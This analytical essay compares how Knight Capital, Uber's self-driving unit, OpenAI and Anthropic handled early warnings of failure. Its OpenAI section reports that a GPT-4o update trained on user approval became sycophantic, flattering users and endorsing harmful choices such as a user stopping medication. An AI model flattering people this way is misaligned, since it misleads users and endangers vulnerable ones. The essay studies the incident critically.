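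Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

### The 97 e-mails

Some customers had placed orders for trading before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, these orders caused an internal system to e-mail a group of Knight's staff. The messages, known as "BNET rejects", named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by 9:30.

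Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. Staff generally did not look at them when they arrived, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had made the messages part of its monitoring.

That is probably right, but the messages look clearer in hindsight than they would have that morning. "Power Peg disabled" could even have reassured someone who knew that Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier. The order also does not give the number of BNET rejects staff received on an ordinary day. If they usually received dozens of harmless ones, ignoring them was a reasonable habit, and staff told to investigate every one would have chased many false alarms.

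An engineer responsible for the update would have had good reason to investigate the messages, because they named a function that should no longer have existed, in a system Knight had just changed, on the first morning of the new program. But the messages went to a group, and the SEC does not identify anyone whose job was to read them.

### A rollback that made the problem worse

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and unintended short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. Its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

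Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that would block further orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

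Knight's technology team tried to fix the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. New orders still arrived with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had run the old code for years without this problem only because no orders were starting Power Peg. Undoing the latest change is usually a sensible first response to a fault, but going back to the old code was dangerous once customers' orders carried the flag. A rollback therefore needs a known safe state, meaning a setup that staff have good reason to think will work with current inputs and connected systems. An AI company could make a similar mistake by restoring an older model but keeping instructions or tools written for its replacement.

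Knight would probably have done better to disconnect SMARS from the market before looking for the fault. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it, and that the firm had no supervisory procedures for responding to incidents.

Knight had also recently had a chance to review its controls. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system with what the SEC called "changes designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring", but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

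Knight paid a $12 million penalty. Its trading losses were far larger and nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

### What Uber's crash record showed

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested its self-driving software in modified Volvo SUVs. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then made recording easier by installing a tablet and gave both jobs to the operator, which allowed the company to run more cars.

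The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which Uber's test cars were driving themselves. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car, including 25 rear-end collisions. In two, pedestrians vandalized the car. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane. In the other, the operator hit a parked car while steering away from an oncoming vehicle.

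This record made other drivers appear to be at fault. The rear-end collisions may have been a weak signal, since a car that brakes unexpectedly is more likely to be hit from behind. But the NTSB did not draw that conclusion, and inattentive drivers run into ordinary cars too. In any case, none of the 37 incidents involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

Uber had clearer evidence of that danger elsewhere. Its operator training covered people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, using motorized dummies as the pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they had encountered such people during tests. But the software did not include crossing in the middle of a block among a pedestrian's likely goals. It could predict such a crossing only if it consistently recognized the person as a pedestrian and tracked their movement.

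### How the design delayed braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching at about 44 miles per hour. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
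| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternated between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The classification changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It changed back to "other", and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It changed to "bicycle" again, steering around her was no longer possible, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
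| 0.02 | The operator began to steer left |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would take unusually hard or abrupt braking. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car gave no warning. If the software then calculated that even the hardest braking it was allowed to use would not prevent the crash, it slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

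Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because false alarms could make a car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Employees told Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal documents, that Uber had turned off emergency braking partly to give its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a comfortable demonstration ride. The two explanations are compatible, because false alarms also make a ride uncomfortable.

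The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, tested a standard car of the same model on a closed course, and it either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

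The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable, since a system under development will make mistakes. But it objected that Uber had weakened several protections at once and was relying on the operator to make up for them. Uber removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before.

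### Who was watching the operator

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

It also listed contributing causes at Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and no adequate measures against complacency. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

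Complacency was predictable because people are bad at watching for failures in an automated system, and they get worse at it as failures become rarer. Uber filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary rules called for dismissal if an operator used a phone while driving. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received an award for her performance a few months earlier.

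Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also had a safety manager's duties, but no experience in safety.

### Robbie Miller's e-mail

Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran the tests, sent the 890-word e-mail on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash. It went to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software. The Information, a technology news site, published the e-mail that December.

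Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operators or the technology. He added that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February", that several operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained, and that Uber rarely fired those who repeatedly broke the rules (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). According to Smart Cities Dive, he also wrote that the cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles and that operators had to take control every one to three miles. One car had driven onto a sidewalk in Pittsburgh, and Miller said Uber "essentially ignored" this for days (Linder, 2018, *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash*).

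These numbers are hard to reconcile with the official count. Damage nearly every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone, but the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in roughly a year and a half. The NTSB's count comes from Uber's records and covers only cars that were driving themselves. Miller may have included damage that happened while operators were driving, or scrapes that nobody recorded as crashes. The NTSB does not mention the e-mail in its findings, so there is no official check on Miller's figures.

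The investigation supports Miller's complaints about management better than it supports the accident figures. The NTSB found that Uber supervised its operators poorly, and nine operators kept their jobs after phone violations, which fits the claim that discipline was lax. The complaint about training has less support, because the operator in the crash had completed a training program of at least three weeks and the NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor.

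Miller asked Uber to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). The NTSB later found that removing that person had taken away a layer of protection. A second employee might have seen Herzberg, or at least discouraged the driver from watching television. Miller did not predict this particular crash, and nothing in the published accounts suggests a warning about the one-second delay.

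Uber told Linder that a manager had replied to Miller that the company would look into the claims and had a plan to review them. The crash happened soon afterwards, and Uber included the concerns in its wider safety review. Miller left the company the same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

Uber could not have investigated everything in the e-mail in five days, but it had time to take a temporary precaution. It could have put two people in each car and run fewer cars while it checked the claims, and would have lost some testing time if Miller had been wrong. It could also have paused the tests altogether, as it did in every city the day after the crash.

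### Who had to read the warning, and who had to answer it

Knight's e-mails failed at the first of the five stages a warning has to pass, because staff did not notice them. Miller's e-mail got much further. Miller had noticed a pattern, interpreted it as dangerous and reported it to the people in charge. One manager replied and promised a review, but the reply led to no change in road testing. The NTSB's account of the group's safety policies describes no rule requiring anyone to decide by a certain date whether testing could continue during the review.

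The two companies therefore needed different remedies. Knight needed to choose which automatic messages mattered and make someone responsible for reading them. At Uber, the right people already had the message, so the company needed a rule for responding to it, such as a deadline for a decision and a named person who had to order a precaution or explain in writing why none was necessary.

A second person could have helped prevent either failure, even if nobody had sent a warning. The SEC thought a simple double-check of Knight's update could have caught the missing server, and Uber had removed its second operator about five months before the crash.

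Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber put two people in every car again, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams. A new "concern reporting" system let any employee report a problem and request a suspension of testing. This would have given Miller a formal way to ask for a pause, but someone else would still have had to agree before the cars stopped.

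## OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o: testers' unease against favorable metrics

In April 2025, OpenAI's decision-makers learned that some expert testers thought a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, felt slightly off. This warning was much vaguer than Robbie Miller's e-mail to Uber's executives, which gave accident rates and asked for a specific precaution. The measured results were good, so OpenAI released the new version. Four days later, the company began to withdraw it because it flattered users and endorsed almost anything they proposed.

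Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a tendency to produce answers that please people even when the answers are false or bad for them. Public knowledge of the case comes mostly from two sources. On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published a postmortem, a written account of the incident, its causes and the remedies. That November, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone had named the fault before the release.

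### Enthusiastic e-mails in March

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received many puzzling e-mails from people amazed by their conversations with ChatGPT. The senders said it understood them better than any person and was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman forwarded the e-mails to some of his lieutenants and told them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the e-mails put the new behavior "on our radar".

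This signal got further than most, since it reached the top of the company and someone had instructions to investigate. But it was easy to explain away, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will attract some strange mail. These users were also delighted with the product, so a company that looked for trouble only in complaints would have missed them.

OpenAI also had no good way to learn how common such conversations were. Its investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report what the lieutenants found or whether the staff preparing the next update heard about the e-mails.

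In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may simply use the chatbot more, so this does not show that it harmed them, but it does mean that frequent use is poor evidence of benefit. OpenAI therefore already had reason to be careful about users' enthusiasm. By April 2025, however, the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had come to treat the rate at which people returned each day or week as an important measure.

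### How a thumbs-up can teach flattery

After a model's basic training, OpenAI gives it prompts and scores its answers with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also click thumbs-up because an answer praised them, and the signal doesn't record why they clicked.

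An invented example shows how this can change a model's behavior. A user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the existing reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If w is the weight that the developer gives to user feedback, then:

total reward = (1 − w) × existing reward + w × user feedback

The candid answer scores higher if the weight w is below 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher if it is above. At w = 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.71 and the flattering answer scores 0.66. At w = 0.5, they score 0.65 and 0.70.

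The same numbers explain how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. If w starts at 0.1 and two changes each add 0.2, either one alone leaves it at 0.3, and a test of that change finds nothing wrong. Both together bring it to 0.5. OpenAI's early assessment of the real update was similar. Its changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial, but in combination they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (Memory allows ChatGPT to draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI saw it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.)

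Earlier research had already shown this problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, used 266 common misconceptions to test models trained to predict human preferences. These models often favored a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception over an accurate one.

Some OpenAI staff had also warned that overusing signals of user preference could make the model unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), as quoted on the personal website ziyunli. The article describes a method called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Users liked the result so much that engineers kept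 relying on such signals in later updates, despite the warnings. The thumbs-up reward therefore added to an approach that staff had already objected to.

### What the checks measured

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the best results for intelligence and safety, which they A/B tested on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then spot-checked HH.

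| Check | What it measured | Result for HH | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ability and personality on prepared tasks | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best candidates | A flattered user is not a malicious one |
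| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and use | The best candidate | Users liked the flattery |
| Spot check | Experienced staff's judgment | "Felt" slightly off | Managers gave the metrics more weight |

OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy is hard to excuse. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work had not become part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI had a written standard, as NASA did for its O-rings, but no measurement that staff could use to see when a model fell short of it.

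The A/B test could not fill this gap because it was not independent of the training. The new reward pushed the model toward answers that users approved of, and the test then measured user approval, so a version that had learned to flatter would do well on both.

Testing the update on more users would not have helped. Suppose 53 percent of users prefer the new version, partly because it flatters them. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the preference might be due to chance. With 100,000, it is about 0.3 points, and the company can be almost certain that users prefer the new version. The larger test measures the preference more precisely but still doesn't show how much of it comes from flattery, and it strengthens the argument for releasing the faulty model.

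If OpenAI had been measuring harm to vulnerable users, the size of its test group would have mattered. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 people would include about seven such users. With so few, even a good measure of harm could easily miss a serious effect.

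### Two accounts of the testers' warning

OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, but that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some indicated that the model's behavior felt slightly off.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. A member of the Model Behavior team told them the team thought HH felt off. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. The team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so its unease probably didn't come from a general dislike of friendly chatbots.

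Both accounts could be accurate. A Slack discussion may not have counted as a formal test result, and a complaint about over-the-top language concerns both tone and sycophancy. Both accounts may also be biased. A company looks less careless for overruling a vague feeling than for overruling a named fault. The employees gave interviews after the fault had become famous, and hindsight may have sharpened their memories. But three people are less likely to have invented a Slack channel than to have misremembered a feeling, so someone at OpenAI had probably identified the problem by name before the launch. Neither account shows whether the people who approved the launch knew that.

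A concern can lose its detail on the way to a decision-maker even if nobody hides anything. Suppose a tester finds that the new model praises eight out of ten terrible business plans and posts the examples in a channel. A colleague summarizes the discussion as "too enthusiastic". The launch document then lists scores for mathematics, coding, safety and user preference, and notes that testers found the model slightly off. A reader cannot tell whether a tester dislikes exclamation marks or has watched the model encourage a dangerous decision. Thiokol's analysis of the O-rings similarly shrank from 18 pages to one. The risk was greater at OpenAI because it had no sycophancy score, so a launch document would have had no obvious place for the finding.

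A concern like this takes fairly little work to quantify. Testers could have given 50 bad plans to HH and to several older versions and counted how many of each version's replies were approving. OpenAI could have postponed the release to make time for this, whereas Roger Boisjoly had only hours to quantify his fears about the cold O-rings.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison praised the detail of OpenAI's postmortem but thought the biggest mistake was putting the automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the testers' spot check.

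That criticism is fair, though the decision was harder than it looks now. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and it has not published how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out well. If they always disliked something, their unease was weak evidence about HH. How much weight it deserved also depends on how much harm a delay would have done. But the company seems to have put the burden of proof on the testers, as Marshall's managers did with Thiokol's engineers, and the testers had no metric to support their concern.

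### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Less than ten minutes later, someone replied that the chatbot had felt like a yes-man lately. Altman soon answered "yeah it glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, and promised a fix, according to techyes' *Openai chatgpt gpt 4o roll back glaze update*. He had acknowledged the fault publicly on release day, three days before OpenAI started to withdraw the update.

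| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout of HH begins |
| Friday 25 April | HH reaches all users, and complaints of flattery begin |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback begins, and the ChatGPT teams meet to find the cause |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman says the rollback is complete for free users and will soon reach paying users |
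| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer postmortem |

Many of the examples users posted were funny, such as one in which a person asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Others were alarming. In a case that Georgetown Law cites, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and the chatbot replied that it was proud of them for speaking out.

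The A/B test may have measured users' preferences correctly despite the public reaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the first complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users. Most people may have liked HH, or not noticed a change, while a small share of the 500 million weekly users ridiculed it enough to force a decision. Their complaints were effective because they included examples that anyone could judge.

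OpenAI changed the system prompt quickly because this needed no retraining. The prompt may also have been partly at fault. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. But prompts influence a model less than further training does, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later acknowledged, so the company still had to replace the model. When staff examined how they had made HH, they concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

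### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, described GG as having "more balanced behavior". GG was more balanced than HH, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

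Knight Capital's rollback made its losses worse because the old code was unsafe with the new orders. OpenAI's rollback reduced the problem, but OpenAI, like Knight, had no version it knew to be safe, so it restored the last one that had not caused a scandal.

GG also shows the weakness of comparing each version only with the one before. If GG was already too flattering, a tester who compared HH with it would have noticed only the additional flattery. Several small increases could pass this way, much as each O-ring result became the baseline for the next. These two updates are a good reason to keep an older model, or a fixed set of questions, as a permanent point of comparison, though they are not enough to establish a long drift at OpenAI.

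### Did the process work?

A defender of OpenAI can point out that the update, unlike Challenger's launch, could be reversed. The company recognized the problem by the second day after the full release, applied a stopgap that night and had most users back on the old version by Tuesday. If OpenAI held back every update that made a tester uneasy, users would wait longer for improvements, including safety improvements. OpenAI argues that no set of tests will catch everything and that real-world use reveals problems with tone and style.

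Much of this is right for HH alone. A reversible release with close monitoring can be a reasonable way to learn. It resembles Ansoff's graduated response only if the early steps are small, and OpenAI went from a small trial to its whole user base in two days. A week at 5 percent of users might have produced the same embarrassing examples while exposing far fewer people.

The defense is much weaker for sycophancy in general. OpenAI caught HH quickly because its flattery was absurd and the people who noticed it did not believe it. GG was less extreme, and people who believed its praise, like those who wrote to Altman in March, had no reason to complain. OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default model until August.

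Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often the chatbot caused a crisis or which version was responsible, but they make it hard to conclude that the rollback solved the problem. In the week of the rollback, Sanmi Koyejo, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully solving sycophancy would require substantial changes in how developers train models.

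### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

OpenAI's main promise in the May postmortem was to treat behavior problems, including hallucination (made-up facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems, as a reason to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease about HH could have been enough to block its launch.

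| Promise | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Block launches over behavior, even on qualitative signals | More behavior tests, but no published example of a block |
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Kept for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Give spot checks more weight | Clinicians rated answers in 2025, but the effect on launch decisions is unknown |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" test before some launches | Hard to judge, since OpenAI promised it only "in some cases" |
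| Improve evaluations and tests of adherence to the Model Spec | New tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies |
| Announce even subtle updates and their known limitations | Kept at least partly for a change to GPT-5 |
| Give users more control over personality | Kept, with a choice of styles and settings for warmth |

The sycophancy tests have the best evidence. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model, OpenAI scored answers to a fixed set of messages that could provoke flattery. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 (lower is better). OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests and found 69 percent less of it among free users and 75 percent less among paying users. This filled an important gap, because the A/B test of HH had recorded only whether people liked the model.

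OpenAI made these measurements itself. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward during training, so the model may partly have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score measures. Georgetown Law had warned of more skillful sycophancy that would be harder to detect. The improvement does have some outside support. In October 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

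That same month OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers for the company and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Pairs of experts agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. This is a good model for spot checks because it turns expert judgment into a number that people at a launch meeting can compare with other metrics, and it also measures how much the experts disagree.

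OpenAI had promised to announce even subtle updates. In August 2025, about a week after releasing GPT-5, it announced a subtle change that made the model warmer and friendlier. According to the notice, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. The developer complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it hadn't before. The notice mentioned no known limitations, so OpenAI kept only part of its promise.

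Whether OpenAI has kept its main promise is much harder to establish. Neither its account of reducing sycophancy in GPT-5 nor the New York Times investigation describes OpenAI blocking a launch because testers were uneasy despite good metrics. The GPT-5 account also gives no sycophancy score that would have stopped the release. A company has little reason to publicize a model it held back, so this silence is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders cannot confirm that it kept the promise either. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked who had authorized the April update. Neither the postmortem nor the Times investigation identifies who did.

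The commercial pressure that favored HH has since grown. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals" in another urgent memo, which the Wall Street Journal obtained. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, took this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if that meant more sycophancy, but the quoted phrase doesn't establish that. OpenAI never promised to stop training on user feedback, and it now has tests that might catch the side effects. But a target for daily users makes it harder for a tester to argue for blocking a popular model.

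Users' preferences have not changed much either. OpenAI took the popularity of GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to Fortune (2026), and a small group of devoted users begged Altman not to shut GPT-4o down. One of them, who would count as a satisfied customer in an A/B test, wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

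Better evidence about the launch decision may come from the courts. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that in June 2026 a group of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI's records on user engagement and sycophancy, among other subjects. OpenAI said it was cooperating. In October at least eight states sued the company under their consumer protection laws. Iowa's complaint accuses ChatGPT of feigning agreeableness and compassion while preying on vulnerable people, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. No court has yet tested these allegations. If the Slack channel and the launch documents become public, they should show what the testers wrote and how much of it reached the person who approved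 HH.

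## Anthropic's quality regressions of 2025 and 2026: user complaints that tests could not reproduce

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. They were right both times, but for weeks Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline. The faults were in the software that runs the models and in a product built around them, and had nothing to do with the models' values. The two episodes show how a company handles scattered complaints when its internal tests look normal.

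OpenAI's expert testers had felt uneasy about GPT-4o before the April update went out. At Anthropic, the warnings came from customers after release, and the staff who investigated could not find the problem at first.

Anthropic published a postmortem each time: *A postmortem of three recent issues* in 2025 and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* in April 2026. Most of the public evidence comes from these two documents. Outsiders could see the symptoms, but they must rely on Anthropic's account of why its staff missed them.

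### Three overlapping bugs in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and tries to give users equally good answers on all of them. On 5 August 2025 its system began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers accidentally sent many more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 percent.

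By then Anthropic had introduced two more bugs, both on servers with Google's chips.

| Bug | Models affected | Start | First fixes | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers |
| Wrong server settings | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Late August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
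| Faulty selection of the next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 4 September | The most probable word sometimes dropped out |

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found these complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persisted. The reports still did not suggest a clear cause, because each bug had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, and many users noticed nothing wrong.

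Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the routine change, but Anthropic's staff did not immediately see the link. The company knew that complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them with recent changes to its systems.

Before a full release, Anthropic's engineers ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried changes on a small "canary" group. The evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

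Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. An engineer might therefore know that someone had received a bad answer but be unable to see the exchange. Most users probably want this protection, so making it easy for them to submit a bad answer with its technical details is a better remedy than relaxing the rules.

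The third bug was hard to reproduce even with an example. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, and engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change for that model anyway. This was a sensible response to a weak signal because the rollback had little downside and the same fault had already appeared in another model.

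Faults that produce error messages are much easier to catch. In January 2026, a mismatch between server settings overloaded part of Anthropic's system, and users of Opus 4.5 saw more errors. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), the two incidents lasted about two hours in total. The routing bug of August 2025 also came from how Anthropic distributed requests, but it produced answers that looked normal, and it lasted a month.

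### How a small fault disappears in an average

A worked example shows why the first bug was so hard to see. All the numbers in it are invented except the 0.8 percent. Suppose that 5 percent of normal answers fail in some way, and that the wrong servers raise this to 30 percent. The overall failure rate is then:

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 30% = 5.2%

A sixfold increase in failures among the affected requests raises the overall failure rate by 0.2 percentage points. In 10,000 answers, the expected number of failures rises from 500 to 520, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 22 in either direction.

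Suppose the company compares answers from before and after the change. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise (80 percent "power") and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of answers it needs in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.002² ≈ 186,000

The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent requirements, and the 0.002 is the difference the company hopes to detect. Because that difference is squared, halving the share of affected requests quadruples the required sample. A test with a few thousand questions would have had almost no chance of detecting it.

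With 16 percent of requests affected, the overall failure rate would be 9 percent, and about 600 answers in each group would be enough to detect the fault. The fault in this example is large but diluted by normal traffic, so comparing the wrong servers directly with the right ones would take only about 35 answers from each. Somebody would first have to think of sorting the answers by server.

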